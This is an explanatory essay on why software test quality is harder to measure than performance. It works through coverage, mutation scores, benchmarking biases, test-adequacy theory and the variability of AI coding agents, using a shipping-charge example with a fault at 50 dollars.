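# Why software testing is harder to measure than performance, and what that means for evaluating AI-written code

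## What a timing and a test result each tell you

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and checking whether it does the right thing. Performance engineering means making a program finish sooner or run on less hardware. The same people often do both. When they speed up a program, they can report its running time before and after, but when they improve its tests, they have no accepted number to report, only a few candidates that programmers still argue about.

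Programmers tend to give two reasons why performance is easier to measure than testing. The first is that performance has ready metrics, such as seconds, requests per second and bytes of memory, which existed before anyone wrote the program. The second is that people can see the value of performance. Users notice a faster page and the company pays less for computers, but when testing catches a mistake in time, there is nothing for anyone to notice. Both claims need checking, and a very small program is enough to show the reason behind the first.

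### A shop with a fault at 50

A shop ships orders of 50 dollars or more free and charges 5 dollars on anything smaller. Its programmer writes:

```
def shipping(total):
    if total > 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

The sign `>` means "greater than", so the program gives free shipping only above 50. A customer whose order comes to exactly 50 should pay nothing for shipping but is charged 5. The mistake in the code is a *fault*, or bug. The wrong charge is a *failure*, meaning wrong behaviour that someone could observe when the program runs. The fault can remain in the code for years without causing a failure if nobody spends exactly 50.

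Suppose the programmer first wants the program to run faster. Each night it processes a batch of orders in 40 seconds. She rewrites the part that reads the orders, and the same batch now takes 25 seconds, a 1.6-fold speed-up. She can measure this without knowing the shop's shipping rule. The faulty program and the correct one differ by a single character and take practically the same time, so the fault doesn't affect her result. Timings can still be inaccurate, for example because the machine is doing other work, but everybody agrees that there is a running time to measure.

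The software tester James Bach (2026), in *Assess Quality, Don't Measure It*, takes his definition of measurement from the International Vocabulary of Metrology, the standard glossary of the science of measurement. On that definition, a property is measurable if it has a magnitude that can be expressed as a number together with a reference. The batch time of 25 seconds qualifies, since 25 is the number and the second is the reference. Bach argues that the quality of a software product does not qualify, because it depends on people and circumstances as well as on the product, and no agreed formula combines these into a value on one scale. He accepts that people can measure clues to quality and use them in a judgement. His argument leaves open whether the quality of a set of tests, which is a narrower matter than the quality of a product, has a scale.

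Treating a speed-up as an improvement assumes that the new version is as correct as the old one. A program that charged every customer 5 dollars without looking at the order would be even faster, but nobody would consider it better. The programmer can usually check this assumption easily by running both versions on the same orders and comparing the charges. Matching charges confirm that the behaviour has stayed the same, including the wrong charge at 50.

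### Two tests that pass

The programmer now writes two tests for the function, one with an order of 80, which should ship free, and one with an order of 20, which should cost 5 to ship. A set of tests is called a *test suite*. Each test gives the program an input, and a *test oracle* determines whether the result is right. Here the oracle is a pair of assertions, lines in the tests that state the expected charge. In other cases it might be a written specification or a second program that people trust. The difficulty of telling correct from incorrect behaviour for a given input is called the "test oracle problem". *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, describes it as a bottleneck in automating tests, because without an automated oracle a person has to judge each result.

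Both tests pass. To decide whether two tests are enough, the programmer needs an *adequacy criterion*, a rule for deciding when a test suite is thorough enough. The most common ones use *coverage*, the share of the code that the suite executes. Statement coverage counts statements, and branch coverage counts the directions a program can take at each decision. The order of 80 goes through the first `return` and the order of 20 goes through the second, so the suite scores 100% on both measures even though the code still contains the fault.

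Stricter forms of coverage do not help here. In *Given that we spend little effort on testing*, Luu remarks that it is easy to reach 100% line coverage while missing very serious bugs. He contrasts it with path coverage, which counts every route through a program, and calls path coverage great but intractable for programs of any real size. The shipping function is small enough to have only two routes, and the two tests take both, so the suite achieves full path coverage too.

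*Oracle-based Test Adequacy Metrics* (Hossain and Dwyer, 2022) lists four conditions for a test to detect a fault, and these explain the result. The test must execute the faulty code, the execution must put the program into a wrong internal state, that state must reach the output, and the oracle must judge the output to be wrong. Coverage requires only the first. An order of 80 executes the faulty comparison, but 80 is both "greater than 50" and "50 or more", so the program takes the right branch and no wrong state arises. An order of 20 is neither, so the program takes the right branch again. Among orders in whole dollars, the wrong comparison gives the wrong answer only for 50.

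A test *triggers* a fault when the fault changes the output, and *detects* it only if the oracle also flags the output as wrong. A test that ran an order of 50 and checked nothing would trigger the fault without detecting it. Hossain and Dwyer point out that a suite with no oracles can reach 100% coverage.

AI systems write tests with the same weakness as the orders of 80 and 20. In *agentic testing*, the programmer Dan Luu had them implement Zstd, a data compression format, in 2026. A common mistake was getting the bit order of a stream backwards. In one run, the system identified the bit order as risky and wrote a test for it, but the test data was a palindrome, so reading it backwards gave the same result and the faulty program passed.

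### A mutant that is the right program

Mutation testing measures a test suite's adequacy by planting faults and counting how many the suite detects. A tool makes copies of the program, called *mutants*, each with one small deliberate change, such as `>` turned into `<`. If at least one test fails on a mutant, the suite has "killed" it, and otherwise the mutant "survives". The *mutation score* is the share of mutants that the suite kills. *Mutation Analysis with Execution Taints* (2024) describes the score as a reliable proxy for a suite's power to reveal faults, a claim that needs testing against real faults. The paper also notes that measuring coverage takes one run of the test suite, while mutation testing can take as many runs as there are mutants.

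Take four mutants of the shipping function. The table gives the charge that each version of the program returns for three orders.

| Version of the program | Order of 80 | Order of 20 | Order of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written, free above 50 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Mutant: free below 50 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Mutant: 1 instead of 0 for large orders | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Mutant: 6 instead of 5 for small orders | 0 | 6 | 6 |
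| Mutant: free at 50 or more | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The tests at 80 and 20 kill the first three mutants. The last one passes both tests because neither tries an order of 50, so the mutation score is three out of four, or 75%. Here the score reveals a gap that coverage did not. Mark Seemann used the same kind of change as an example on his programming blog, ploeh, in February 2026. If "greater than" can become "greater than or equal" without any test failing, he writes, the tests have missed an edge case.

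The surviving mutant is also the correct program, but the scoring procedure cannot detect this. *A Theoretical Framework for Understanding Mutation-Based Testing Methods* (2016) explains that mutation adequacy rests on the differences between each mutant and the original program, and the original may itself be wrong. The mutant's survival shows that the tests cannot distinguish it from the original. The programmer has to ask the shop which program it wanted.

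Suppose she doesn't ask. To raise the score, she runs the program on an order of 50, sees that it returns 5, and writes a test that asserts 5. The new test passes on the existing code and fails on the last mutant, so the suite has now killed all four mutants and its mutation score rises from 75% to 100%. But when somebody corrects the comparison, the test at 50 will fail, and that person will have to work out whether the correction or the test is wrong.

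If she had asked, she would have written a test asserting 0, watched it fail, and corrected the program. The same kinds of change to the corrected program again produce four mutants, and her three tests kill them all. So the suite scores 100% whether it asserts the wrong output or has exposed the fault and led her to fix it.

A test suite can be wrong in two ways, and these cases show both. The suite with tests at 80 and 20 passes a wrong program, which is a *false acceptance*. The suite with the bad test at 50 also passes a wrong program, and it fails the correct one, which is a *false rejection*.

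The bad test at 50 still has some use, because it records present behaviour and would give a warning if a later change to the code altered that behaviour by accident. Programmers call this regression testing, and much everyday testing is of this kind. Pike (2026), in *Link*, quotes a passage in which Jenn Cooper, chief technology officer of the software company Forestwalk, says that tests verify that code does what it did before, and that whether that was right is a separate question.

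AI often writes tests that lock faults in. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, took 145 past changes to three open-source projects, SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, and planted faults that the projects' own tests missed. They gave a language model the code before each change and the faulty code after it, but not the correct version, and had it write tests for the changed lines. Depending on the project, between 8% and 17% of the tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code, like the test that asserts 5. Only 2.4% to 4.8% did the reverse and revealed the fault. Most of the rest gave the same result on both versions.

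The faults were artificial, so the exact shares may differ for real programming mistakes, but the mechanism does not depend on the faults being artificial. Existing tools for generating regression tests keep a test only if it passes on the current code, and they repair or discard the others. Applied to the shop, such a tool would keep the test that asserts 5 at an order of 50 and discard the one that asserts 0. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) found a similar imbalance. When models worked from buggy code, about 3% of their tests failed on that code and passed on the fixed version. The models also wrote substantially more tests that asserted the buggy behavior than they did when working from fixed code.

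### Why the scores are not like seconds

A programmer would like to know what share of her program's faults her test suite detects. To work that out, she would need a list of the faults, and if she had one, she would fix them and no longer need the number. Coverage and mutation testing instead count things a tool can list, which are pieces of code for coverage and artificial changes to the code for mutation testing.

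The mutation score depends on which mutants the tool lists. Suppose it also changed the threshold in the original program from 50 to 51. This fifth mutant returns the same charges as the original for orders of 80, 20 and 50, so it survives, and the suite that scored 100% now scores 80% although no test has changed. By contrast, any working clock would give the same time for a batch that takes 25 seconds. Coverage varies less between tools than the mutation score does, since two tools that count branches in the same way will agree, but it only measures how much code ran. Seemann considers both coverage and mutation testing as ways to judge machine-written tests and finds neither particularly reassuring.

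The scores may still be informative. The surviving mutant did lead to the right place, and a suite that never ran the second `return` would plainly be worse than one that did. A number can be a useful sign of something it does not measure. Experiments are needed to find out how good a sign these scores are. The shipping function is no evidence either way, because it was written to expose their weaknesses.

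### Coding agents and the question they raise

The contrast matters more now that machines do much of the programming. A *coding agent* is a language model that writes, runs and revises code over many steps. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which builds such models, describes agents in general as calling tools and adapting to intermediate results over many turns. For a coding agent, these include timings and test results. The agent uses them to decide what to try next, so a poor measurement can lead it to make the wrong change as well as misstate how good the code is.

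Repeatedly changing code and checking the result works well when the check is a timing. In *There's no reason for software to be slow anymore*, Luu spent a few minutes instructing an agent to speed up ripgrep, a text-search tool, and then timed the result on searches from his own machine. A few very simple long-running searches ran two to four times faster. On a more representative set that he had held back, the gain was about 7%. Both gains were measured directly from the running times.

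Reports about AI-written tests are worse. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu writes that everyone he has spoken to who cares about testing rates the tests that models produce by default between worthless and marginally useful. When he told agents in the Zstd experiment to use particular testing techniques by name, they mostly applied the techniques superficially.

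Luu wonders why the companies that train these models have made them good at well-defined speed problems but left them poor at testing. He suggests either that few people know effective testing techniques, so nobody has thought to train for them, or that testing is for some reason much harder to turn into a training task. The shipping example gives some support to the second explanation. A training task for speed needs a clock and a check that the output is still right. A task that rewarded a higher mutation score would have rewarded the test that asserts 5. But a trainer who had planted the fault would know the correct charge and could reward the test that asserts 0 instead, so the difficulty may not be fundamental.

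The questions are how far the contrast between performance and testing holds, what causes it, and whether anyone can measure test quality well enough to grade agents' code or guide the agents as they write it.

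## How performance is measured, and how the measurements go wrong

Performance engineers mostly measure latency, throughput and resource use. *Latency* is the time one task takes from start to finish, such as 25 seconds for the shop's nightly batch. *Throughput* is the amount of work a system completes per unit of time, such as orders per second. *Resource use* includes memory and electricity. These three can change independently. If the shop ran two batches side by side on two processor cores, throughput would roughly double, but each batch would still take 25 seconds. The programmer therefore has to choose which measure to improve, depending on who is waiting and who pays for the machines.

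### Where the time goes

A *profiler* records how much of a program's running time each part takes, often by interrupting the program many times a second and noting which function is running. Suppose it shows that the shop's original 40-second batch spent 20 seconds reading orders and 0.8 seconds calculating shipping charges. The programmer now knows where to work and can calculate how much time she could save before she writes any code.

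The calculation uses Amdahl's law. If one part of a program takes a fraction p of the running time, and somebody makes that part s times faster, then for the whole program:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The term 1 − p is the fraction of the time that stays the same, and p/s is what remains of the part that changed. Reading orders takes half of the batch time, so p is 0.5. If she makes the reading four times faster, the speed-up is 1 / (0.5 + 0.125) = 1.6, and the batch time falls from 40 seconds to 25. Even if reading took no time, the other 20 seconds would remain, so the speed-up cannot exceed a factor of 2. For the shipping calculation p is only 0.02, so even eliminating it would speed up the batch by a factor of only about 1.02.

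The law was originally about computers with many processors, where the part of a program that has to run in sequence limits the gain from adding more of them. Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2009), in *Roofline*, call it the best-known example of a performance bound and propose another, which depends on the hardware. A processor has a maximum rate of arithmetic, and its memory has a maximum rate of delivering data, called bandwidth. A program's *operational intensity* is the number of operations it performs for each byte that moves between main memory and the processor's caches, the small fast memories that hold recently used data. The bound is whichever limit the program reaches first:

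attainable rate = the smaller of (peak arithmetic rate) and (memory bandwidth × operational intensity)

Their example is the AMD Opteron X2, a processor with a peak of 17.6 billion arithmetic operations per second and a memory bandwidth of 15 billion bytes per second. A program that performs one operation per byte can reach at most 15 billion operations per second, because it must wait for memory. For a second program that performs two operations per byte, the memory could support 30 billion operations per second, so the limit is the processor's peak of 17.6 billion. The next model, the Opteron X4, had slightly more than four times the arithmetic peak but the same memory bandwidth. On the X4, the second program's limit rises to 30 billion, while the first program's limit stays at 15 billion.

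Williams and colleagues also mark lower "ceilings" that a program cannot pass without a particular improvement. On the X2, code with a poor balance of additions and multiplications stays below 8.8 billion operations per second, and code that also fails to run instructions in parallel stays below 2.2 billion. The gap between two ceilings is the most a programmer can gain from the corresponding improvement, so she can decide what to try first. Someone planning a new test has no such bound, because she doesn't know which faults remain.

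### How SPEC scores a computer

Comparing two computers requires running the same work on both. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation, or SPEC, is a non-profit organisation founded in 1988 whose members include hardware makers, software companies and universities. It released the current version of its processor benchmark suite, SPEC CPU 2026, on 5 May 2026 (SPEC, 2026). The suite contains 52 benchmarks, most of which come from real applications, such as a chess program, a Python interpreter and an ocean model. The previous version, from 2017, has more than 40,000 score reports (Li, Jacob and colleagues, 2026, *SPEC CPU2026*).

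The score for each benchmark is the time on a fixed reference machine, a Lenovo server with a processor from 2019, divided by the time on the machine under test. In SPEC's example, a program that plays the board game Othello took 37,556 seconds on the reference machine and 2,956 on another, for a score of 12.70. For throughput, the tester runs several copies at once and multiplies the ratio by the number of copies. The tester either runs the suite three times and takes the median for each benchmark, or runs it twice and takes the slower result. The overall score is the geometric mean of the ratios, which is the nth root of the product of all n ratios. With this kind of average, a different reference machine would multiply every overall score by the same factor, so the choice of reference doesn't affect how any two computers compare.

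SPEC also lists mistakes from real benchmarks. If a benchmark runs a loop a billion times and never prints the result, a compiler, the software that translates source code into processor instructions, may delete the loop as useless and appear a billion times faster than its competitor. A program that hits an error may finish in half the time because it skipped half the work. SPEC CPU therefore checks each program's output against a stored answer, allowing for small numerical differences. This check is a test oracle, and a relatively easy one to build, because the inputs are fixed and somebody has worked out the answers beforehand.

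The claim that performance has ready metrics therefore holds for time in seconds, but less so for a score that people can compare. In its latest public search, SPEC considered 33 candidate programs and accepted 24, after work to make them run the same way on different systems.

### Details that should not matter

Even the plain running time of one program on one machine can mislead. In *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!*, Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues (2009) tested whether programs compiled with gcc, a widely used compiler, ran faster at optimisation level O3 than at the less aggressive O2. They took 12 programs from the 2006 version of SPEC CPU and ran each one 5,940 times, varying two details that should not have affected the answer.

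One detail was the size of the environment, a block of text settings that a Unix system gives every program when it starts. The researchers enlarged it by lengthening a setting the programs never used. The other detail was link order, the order in which a tool joins a program's separately compiled pieces into one file.

On a machine with an Intel Core 2 processor, O3 made a fluid dynamics program called lbm between 12% slower and 9% faster, depending on the size of the environment. For perlbench, which interprets the Perl language, the effect of O3 ranged from a slowdown of at least 7% to a speed-up of at least 8% across 33 link orders. Five of the 12 programs switched between slowdown and speed-up as the link order changed, and four did so as the environment grew.

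Most programs were less sensitive than these. The median gap between a program's best and worst result on the Core 2 was 2 percentage points for link order and 1 for environment size. On an older Pentium 4, the median gaps were 8 and 4 points. Intel's compiler gave similar results, although the researchers had expected it to suit Intel's processors better.

The cause is the program's position in memory. The environment sits next to the stack, where a program keeps its local variables, so a longer environment moves the stack to a different address. Caches and other parts of a processor work faster with some addresses than with others, even when the program does the same work. The researchers checked this explanation by fixing the stack's address. The effect of environment size then disappeared for every program except perlbench, which copies the environment into another part of memory and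 so shifts its other data too.

Repeating the runs would not have exposed the problem, because the five runs at each setting agreed closely. A researcher who used only one setting would have had a precise but possibly wrong answer. Averaging over many programs didn't remove the problem either, since the average speed-up still varied by 7% between settings. Mytkowicz and colleagues also surveyed 133 papers from four conferences, 88 of which had a section on experiments, and found none that dealt adequately with this kind of bias. The median speed-up in those papers was 10%, which is small enough for the bias to matter, although the survey doesn't show which results were wrong.

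To correct for this, they deliberately varied the details. They combined 22 link orders with 22 environment sizes, ran perlbench three times in each of the 484 combinations, and estimated that O3 made it 0.7% faster, give or take 0.3%. That is a much smaller effect than most of the single settings suggested. But this method averages out only the details that somebody thought to vary.

### Moving the program while it runs

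In 2013, Curtsinger and Berger proposed a more thorough remedy in *STABILIZER*. They point out that a compiled program has one arrangement in memory, so running it a thousand times samples only that arrangement. Any change to the code also moves other parts of the program, so comparing the old and new versions mixes the effect of the change with the chance effects of the two arrangements.

The Stabilizer tool moves a program's functions to new random addresses every half second and also randomises the spacing of the stack and the position of other data. A single run therefore includes many memory arrangements, and the effects of lucky and unlucky ones tend to cancel out. The tool slows programs down by a median of 6.7%, but it slows both versions in a comparison.

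Curtsinger and Berger used it to compare the optimisation levels of LLVM, another compiler, on 18 programs from SPEC CPU2006. Going from O2 to O3 made a statistically significant difference to nine programs, three of which became slower. Across all 18 programs, the p-value was 0.264. If O3 had no overall effect, chance alone would produce a result at least this strong about 26% of the time, so they could not distinguish its effect from noise. The step from O1 to O2 had a p-value of 0.09, also above the usual threshold of 0.05. These results show how hard it is to establish a small average gain, even with a good clock. They don't prove that the optimisations are useless, since many individual programs did change.

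People can observe directly how long a program takes, but they have to infer the effect of a change. *Inference of Component Effect on System Performance* (2026) similarly distinguishes measurement error from confounding, in which something other than the change under study affects the result. It argues that earlier research often treated confounding as error that would average out.

### What repetition can fix

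Some variation averages out over repeated runs. *Statistically Rigorous Java Performance Evaluation* (Georges, Buytaert and Eeckhout, 2007) lists reasons why the same Java program takes a different time on each run. For example, the system may choose different parts of the program to compile while it runs, or stop at different moments to reclaim unused memory. If the runs are independent, the uncertainty of their average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so four times as many runs halve it.

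Kalibera and Jones (2020), in *Quantifying Performance Changes with Effect Size Confidence Intervals*, examined 122 papers and found 65 that reported a performance change as a ratio of running times. Hardly any of the 65 gave the uncertainty of that ratio. *Measuring Tabular Data Formats Cold* (2026), a comparison of file formats, followed better practice by running its measurements in random order over several sessions and reporting each ratio with an interval.

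Running benchmarks in random order does not always prevent bias, because one run can affect the next, for instance by leaving data in a cache. *The Right Call for Software Benchmarking* (2026) analyses designs that group runs into blocks of constant size, including the common practice of running two versions in pairs. It gives examples in which every block has the same bias, so adding more blocks does not remove it.

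Most programmers can do without such precautions. *How to benchmark* (2026), a practical guide, advises that running benchmarks the way people normally run programs usually works well enough, and that elaborate procedures matter when the differences are very small. The shop's improvement from 40 seconds to 25 is far larger than the biases in the compiler experiments, while a claimed gain of 2% would need randomised arrangements. But Mytkowicz and colleagues also wrote a tiny loop whose running time often changed by about 33% with the size of the environment, and once by almost 300%.

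### Timing the wrong work

A measurement can be precise and unbiased but still use the wrong workload. SPEC itself advises buyers that the ideal benchmark is their own application with their own data, and that no standard benchmark can fully replace it.

SPEC alters the programs it uses as benchmarks so that they run on many kinds of computer and give repeatable results. *Adaptation Fidelity of SPEC CPU®2026* (Al-Otoom and Madhav, 2026) compares the speed of 23 altered programs with that of the originals on one Ampere machine. Both authors work at Ampere, which makes server processors. With a single copy running, 20 of the altered programs ran at between 0.94 and 1.18 times the speed of the original. The largest differences were in the chess program Stockfish, which ran at 0.62 times its original speed, and the database SQLite, which ran at 1.44 times.

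A profiler helped find the causes. In the original Stockfish, the function that evaluates chess positions took 77% less time because it used processor-specific instructions that SPEC had removed. In SQLite, SPEC had changed the format of some numbers, and the original format needed slow software routines on this machine. The result can also depend on how busy the computer is. The original Othello program wrote its output after every character, while SPEC's version did so once per board. With one copy running, the two versions were within about 3% of each other, but with 192 copies SPEC's version was 1.71 times as fast.

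SPEC rejected some programs because it could not adapt them faithfully. Tom's Hardware reports that these included llama.cpp and whisper.cpp, two AI programs whose portable versions no longer behaved like the originals.

Even a benchmark that faithfully copies a real program represents only programs that resemble it. Li and colleagues compared SPEC CPU 2026 with DCPerf, a set of benchmarks modelled on the services in large data centres. The processor failed to find its next instruction in the fastest cache 2.26 times per thousand instructions in SPEC's integer throughput programs and 17.41 times in DCPerf. Reducing these misses would probably benefit DCPerf much more than SPEC. However, the programs that coordinate AI agents fell within the range that SPEC CPU 2026 covers, so the suite may be a reasonable substitute for them.

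Running SPEC more times would make its score more precise but no more representative of data-centre workloads. The ripgrep speed-up had the same problem on a smaller scale, because it was much larger on a few simple searches than on searches closer to real use.

### Fifty runs of a coding agent

Coding agents add another source of variation, because an agent given the same task twice will usually write different code. Luu measured this in 2026 by repeatedly asking agents to speed up programs written in WebAssembly, a low-level format that web browsers can run. He ran one of the best models then available, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 50 times at its "xhigh" setting, which makes it spend more effort on a problem.

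On the first task, runs of GPT-5.5 at this setting had a standard deviation of 0.075, on a scale where 1.0 means no speed-up. Among all the GPT models and settings he tried, the best averaged 1.055 and the worst 0.986, a gap of 0.069. So a typical run of GPT-5.5 fell further from its own average than the best average was from the worst.

Comparing a single run of each condition is therefore unreliable. If both conditions varied as much as GPT-5.5 did, and the results were normally distributed, the worse one would look better about one time in four. With 50 runs of each, the uncertainty of each average would fall to about 0.011, and the gap of 0.069 would be clear.

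Luu tested "caveman mode", an add-on that makes a model answer very tersely to save money. After one run of each mode, caveman mode had a speed-up of 1.027, against 0.987 for the standard mode. After two runs, both averaged 1.0. After 50, the averages were 1.03 and 1.01, with a p-value of 0.1, so it was still uncertain whether caveman mode produced faster code. The difference in cost was clearer, at about $18 a run for caveman mode and $24 for the standard mode.

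On a second optimisation task, caveman mode probably gave worse code than the standard mode. Running the first task more times would not have revealed this. The ranking of models also depended on the task. GPT-5.4 did better than GPT-5.5 on the first task but worse when the agents had to write a program that plays a card game. Results from a short game-playing task could also be misleading. Anthropic's Opus models did much better on it than the GPT models, but when Luu supervised a longer project to build a really strong player, his impression, which he did not measure, was that GPT did better.

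Luu wrote each of these tasks in about 15 seconds, so they are weak evidence about how good the models are in general, but better evidence about how much their results vary. He checked the unusual results for cheating and found none, and the slowest programs were still slow when he ran them again on a machine with little else running. This suggests that much of the variation came from the code the agents wrote rather than from measurement error. Benchmarks that grade AI-written optimisations have to allow for both sources of variation.

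### Why a wrong timing is easier to correct

In all these cases people discovered the mistake by timing something else, such as another arrangement in memory, the original program or a different task. They could do this because what they cared about was running time itself. The shop's programmer can settle most doubts about her speed-up by running both versions on the real orders for a few nights. She cannot be sure about next year's orders, but she can time those too when they arrive.

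Noise affects coverage less than it affects running time. If she ran the tests at 80 and 20 a million times, they would pass every time and coverage would always be 100%. The problem is closer to that of a benchmark with the wrong workload, since the score is repeatable but may not reflect what she wants to know. She can check speed by timing the real work instead, but real use is a much less reliable check for testing. The shipping fault appears only in orders of exactly 50 dollars, and even then the shop learns of it only if someone knows that the charge should have been zero.

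## What logic says about an adequate test suite

In 1972 the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. In *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975), John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart described conditions under which testing could show their absence. They proved that a program is correct if it passes a suite that satisfies a criterion with two properties, which they called reliability and validity. Passing a suite with full coverage does not guarantee that a program is correct.

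### Reliable and valid criteria

Both properties concern a criterion together with a particular program. A criterion is *reliable* if the program either passes every suite that satisfies the criterion or fails every one. It is *valid* if, whenever the program gives a wrong answer for some input, the program fails at least one suite that satisfies the criterion. *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, a 1997 survey by Zhu, Hall and May, gives both definitions in much the same form.

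If a program passes a suite that satisfies a reliable and valid criterion, and every test asserts the right answer, then the program gives no wrong answers. Suppose it gave a wrong answer for some input. Validity would then guarantee that another suite satisfying the criterion fails. But reliability means that the suites satisfying the criterion either all pass or all fail, which contradicts the first suite's passing.

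The shipping function charges 5 dollars on an order of exactly 50 dollars, when shipping should be free. This example shows how one of the properties can hold without another. The table assumes that orders are in whole dollars and that the assertions are correct.

| Criterion | Suites that satisfy it | Reliable | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full branch coverage | Orders of 80 and 20 pass, orders of 80 and 50 fail | No | Yes |
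| One order of 80 and nothing else | Always pass | Yes | No |
| Any suite with an order of 50 | Always fail | Yes | Yes |

Later papers sometimes use the words more loosely. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) describes a reliable test as one that always produces the same output. The tests at 80 and 20 meet that description, yet branch coverage is not reliable for this program in the 1975 sense.

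Only the last criterion in the table has both properties, and nobody would choose it without already suspecting a fault at 50. Elaine Weyuker and Thomas Ostrand examined this dependence on the faults in 1980 and showed that, for any given program, every criterion is reliable, valid or both. If a criterion is not valid, the program has a fault that no satisfying suite reveals. All those suites then pass, so the criterion is reliable. Having just one of the properties therefore doesn't set a criterion apart. For a correct program, every criterion has both, because no suite can fail.

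The properties also change when the program does. Suppose the programmer corrects the comparison, and a colleague later adds a discount that goes wrong on orders above 1,000 dollars. A suite with a single order of 50 now passes, while a suite with orders of 50 and 2,000 fails. The same criterion, "any suite with an order of 50", is therefore no longer reliable.

In *Theories of Program Testing and the Application of Revealing Subdomains* (1980), Weyuker and Ostrand proposed working with parts of the input range instead. A part is *revealing* if a wrong answer anywhere in it means that every suite the criterion accepts for that part will fail. In the simplest case, the program is right on every input in the part or wrong on every one, so a single test shows which. The original shipping function has three such parts: orders below 50, orders of exactly 50, and orders above 50. Three tests are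 enough if the programmer knows that 50 needs its own part. She could reasonably guess this from the shop's rule, since programmers often make mistakes at boundaries, but the guess covers only the kinds of mistake she has thought of.

### Why no procedure can supply the criterion

Testing every possible input is reliable and valid for every program. It might be practical for the shop, since a computer could run a million whole-dollar orders in seconds, but somebody would have to supply the correct charge for each one. Most programs have far more possible inputs. A function of two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸, which would take about 10²² years to test at a billion per second.

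A smaller suite cannot give the same guarantee if the rule for choosing it ignores the code, because for any input it leaves out, some program fails on that input alone and still passes the suite. Nor can an algorithm read each program and its specification and always produce a finite suite that settles whether the program is correct. As Zhu and colleagues recount, William Howden's 1976 work showed that no computable criterion meets both of Goodenough and Gerhart's requirements.

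We can see why by wrapping any program Q in a second program. Given a whole number n, the second program runs Q for n steps, then returns 1 if Q has finished and 0 if it has not. Its specification requires it to always return 0, so it is correct only if Q never finishes. If the imagined procedure existed, anyone could apply it to the second program, run the tests, and learn whether Q ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program.

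Despite Turing's result, people can still prove that particular programs are correct, or that a particular criterion is reliable and valid for one of them. Goodenough and Gerhart acknowledged that the practical value of their theorem depends on being able to show when a test is reliable. But showing that a criterion is both reliable and valid, without knowing whether the program is correct, can be as hard as proving the program correct directly, because every suite that satisfies such a criterion must expose a fault if the program has one.

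### Rules that any criterion should obey

Researchers then turned from ideal criteria to usable ones, and needed a way to tell a sensible criterion from a poor one. In *Axiomatizing software test data adequacy*, Weyuker (1986) proposed axioms, or basic requirements, for criteria used to decide when to stop testing.

One axiom, *applicability*, is that every program must have at least one adequate suite. Suppose a program checks whether an order is above 50 and then whether it is below 20. The two checks create four paths, but no order can be both above 50 and below 20, so no suite can satisfy a criterion that requires all four. Frankl and Weyuker (1988), in *An Applicable Family of Data Flow Testing Criteria*, found that most criteria that select paths through a program fail the axiom for this reason. They revised a family of criteria that follow each variable from where it receives a value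 to where the program uses it.

Impossible routes are common in real code. Weyuker later studied two groups of programs using a strict criterion from this family and found that, on average, 49% of the required routes in one group and 56% in the other were impossible. A tester who has covered 60% of the routes such a criterion requires may therefore have little left to test or a great deal.

Another axiom is that an adequate suite does not always have to contain every possible input, which excludes exhaustive testing as a general standard. The empty suite is never adequate, which excludes a rule such as "stop as long as no test has failed".

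*Monotonicity* means that adding tests to an adequate suite cannot make it inadequate. The original definition of mutation adequacy broke this axiom because it also required the program to give correct output on every test. A rule requiring full branch coverage with all tests passing would have the same defect. Under that rule, the shop's tests at 80 and 20 would be adequate, but adding a correct test at 50 would make them inadequate because it exposes the fault. Weyuker suggested dropping the correctness requirement from mutation adequacy, which would separate how thorough a suite is from whether the program passes it.

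Several axioms concern the structure of the code. Two programs that always give the same answers may still need different tests. If the shop stored its charges in a list, with one entry for each possible order, any entry could be wrong, and three tests would be far too few. Adequate tests for each part of a program don't guarantee an adequate test of the whole, or vice versa.

Weyuker showed that the axioms are consistent and that only two of five existing criteria satisfied all of them. But satisfying such axioms is weak evidence that a criterion is good. For example, a rule could be that a suite is adequate if it includes an order whose dollar amount equals the number of characters in the code. The shipping function has 69 characters, counting spaces and line breaks, so one order of 69 dollars would be enough. This absurd rule satisfies monotonicity and the axioms about applicability and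 the empty suite.

Weyuker added three axioms in 1988 to exclude unsuitable notions of adequacy. One is that renaming variables must not affect whether a suite is adequate. Renaming `total` to `amount` makes the function 71 characters long, so the absurd rule violates this axiom. Several critics still questioned whether axioms could usefully compare criteria, since most criteria in use satisfied the same axioms.

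Hong Zhu and Patrick Hall applied the same approach to scores between 0 and 1. Their axioms give no tests a score of 0 and all possible tests a score of 1. Adding tests never lowers the score, and a given group of tests adds less to a large suite than to a small one contained in it. Many different scores satisfy these axioms, and Zhu and colleagues report a proof that not all of them can be converted into one another. Few existing scores can be converted this way. For example, no formula converts branch coverage to a mutation score as dividing by 60 converts seconds to minutes. When the shop's programmer added a test at 50, her mutation score rose but branch coverage stayed at 100%.

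### Stricter criteria can find fewer faults

Researchers most often compare criteria by *subsumption*. One criterion subsumes another if, for every program, every suite that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. Branch coverage subsumes statement coverage, for example, because a suite that takes every branch also runs every statement that any input can reach. Dick Hamlet questioned in 1989 whether the stricter criterion finds more faults, and Phyllis Frankl and Elaine Weyuker proved in 1993 that it does not always do so.

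Suppose the shop's orders range from 1 to 100 whole dollars. Full branch coverage needs one order from 1 to 50 and one from 51 to 100. Now suppose a manager who worries about small parcels introduces a stricter rule: one order from 1 to 25 and one from 51 to 100. Any suite that satisfies the manager's rule also has full branch coverage for this function. If a tester picks one order at random from each required range, the chance of finding a fault is:

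chance = 1 − (1 − m₁/d₁) × (1 − m₂/d₂)

Here d₁ and d₂ are the numbers of orders in the two ranges, and m₁ and m₂ are how many of those orders give a wrong charge. For branch coverage the chance is 1 − (1 − 1/50) × (1 − 0/50), or 2%. For the manager's rule it is zero, because neither range contains the order of 50. Both suites have two tests, so the difference doesn't come from their size.

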